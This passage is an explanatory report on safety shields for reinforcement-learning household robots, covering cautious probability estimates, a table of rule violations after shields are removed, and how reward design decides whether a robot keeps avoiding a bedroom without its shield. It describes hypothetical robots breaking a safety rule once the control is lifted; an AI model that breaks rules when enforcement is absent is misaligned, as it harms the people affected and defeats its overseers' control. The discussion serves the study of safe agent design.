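The researchers also tested a shield that used the single most likely value of each probability. Robots with this shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few. The safety figures are fairly coarse, since each comes from 15 test runs of three trained robots.

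A household example shows why caution takes so much data. Suppose a robot has passed a sleeper's door ten times without waking anyone. The most likely value for the chance of waking the sleeper is then zero, so a shield that used it would let the robot pass freely. But if the true chance were 20%, ten quiet passes would happen about one time in nine. A 95% interval of the kind Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use runs from 0 to 31% after ten quiet passes and from 0 to 3.6% after a hundred. If the resident accepts a 5% chance of being woken, the cautious shield needs 72 quiet passes before it lets the robot pass freely. In practice it would need more, because its confidence level must cover all its estimates at once. A simulator can supply thousands of samples of slippery floors, but hardly any of how lightly a particular person sleeps.

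### Taking the shield away

Carr and colleagues found that a robot can sometimes do without its shield after training, although Alshiekh and colleagues hold that the shield has to stay. Carr's team trained robots with a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 attempts, then removed it either all at once or by slowly lowering its probability of being active from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of attempts in which the robot broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks.

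| | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, the robots still broke the rule about half as often as those that had never had one. Only gradual removal reduced violations to a few. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. This is compatible with Alshiekh and colleagues' point that nothing guarantees safety without the shield.

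Removing the shield gradually worked because the reward already penalised what the shield prevented. When the shield was off and the robot did something forbidden, it could end up with a negative reward. The robot learned from a few such failures while the shield still prevented most of them.

With the bedroom rule, the same procedure would teach the robot the opposite. Whenever the robot explored the bedroom with the shield off, it would deliver the cup in four moves and earn 0.729. Suppose the penalty rule has left the bedroom's entry at −1, and each trip moves it halfway towards what the trip earned. The entry rises to −0.14, 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.62, so after four trips the robot prefers the bedroom to the hallway. Under the credit rule, one trip is enough because the two entries were tied.

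A robot that stops learning and exploring when it loses its shield may keep to the hallway, but this depends on details that the resident cannot see. If it trained under the penalty rule, the hallway has the higher entry, so the robot uses it. If it trained under the credit rule, it enters the bedroom on about half its trips. If it trained under a preemptive shield, the bedroom's entry still has its starting value of 0, which is lower than the hallway's 0.590, so it also uses the hallway. But if the programmer had given a reward of −1 for every move instead of rewarding the delivery, the hallway's entry would be about −4.7. The bedroom's 0 would then be higher, and the robot would drive into the bedroom on its first trip without the shield.

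The robot will keep following the preference after the shield is removed only if the preference is part of the reward. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.139 for entering the bedroom is enough. The rule then becomes a soft preference, which the robot drops if the hallway route grows long enough. The robot also has to detect when it enters the bedroom during training, which requires the same map or camera as the shield. Once that is in place, keeping the shield adds only a table look-up per move.
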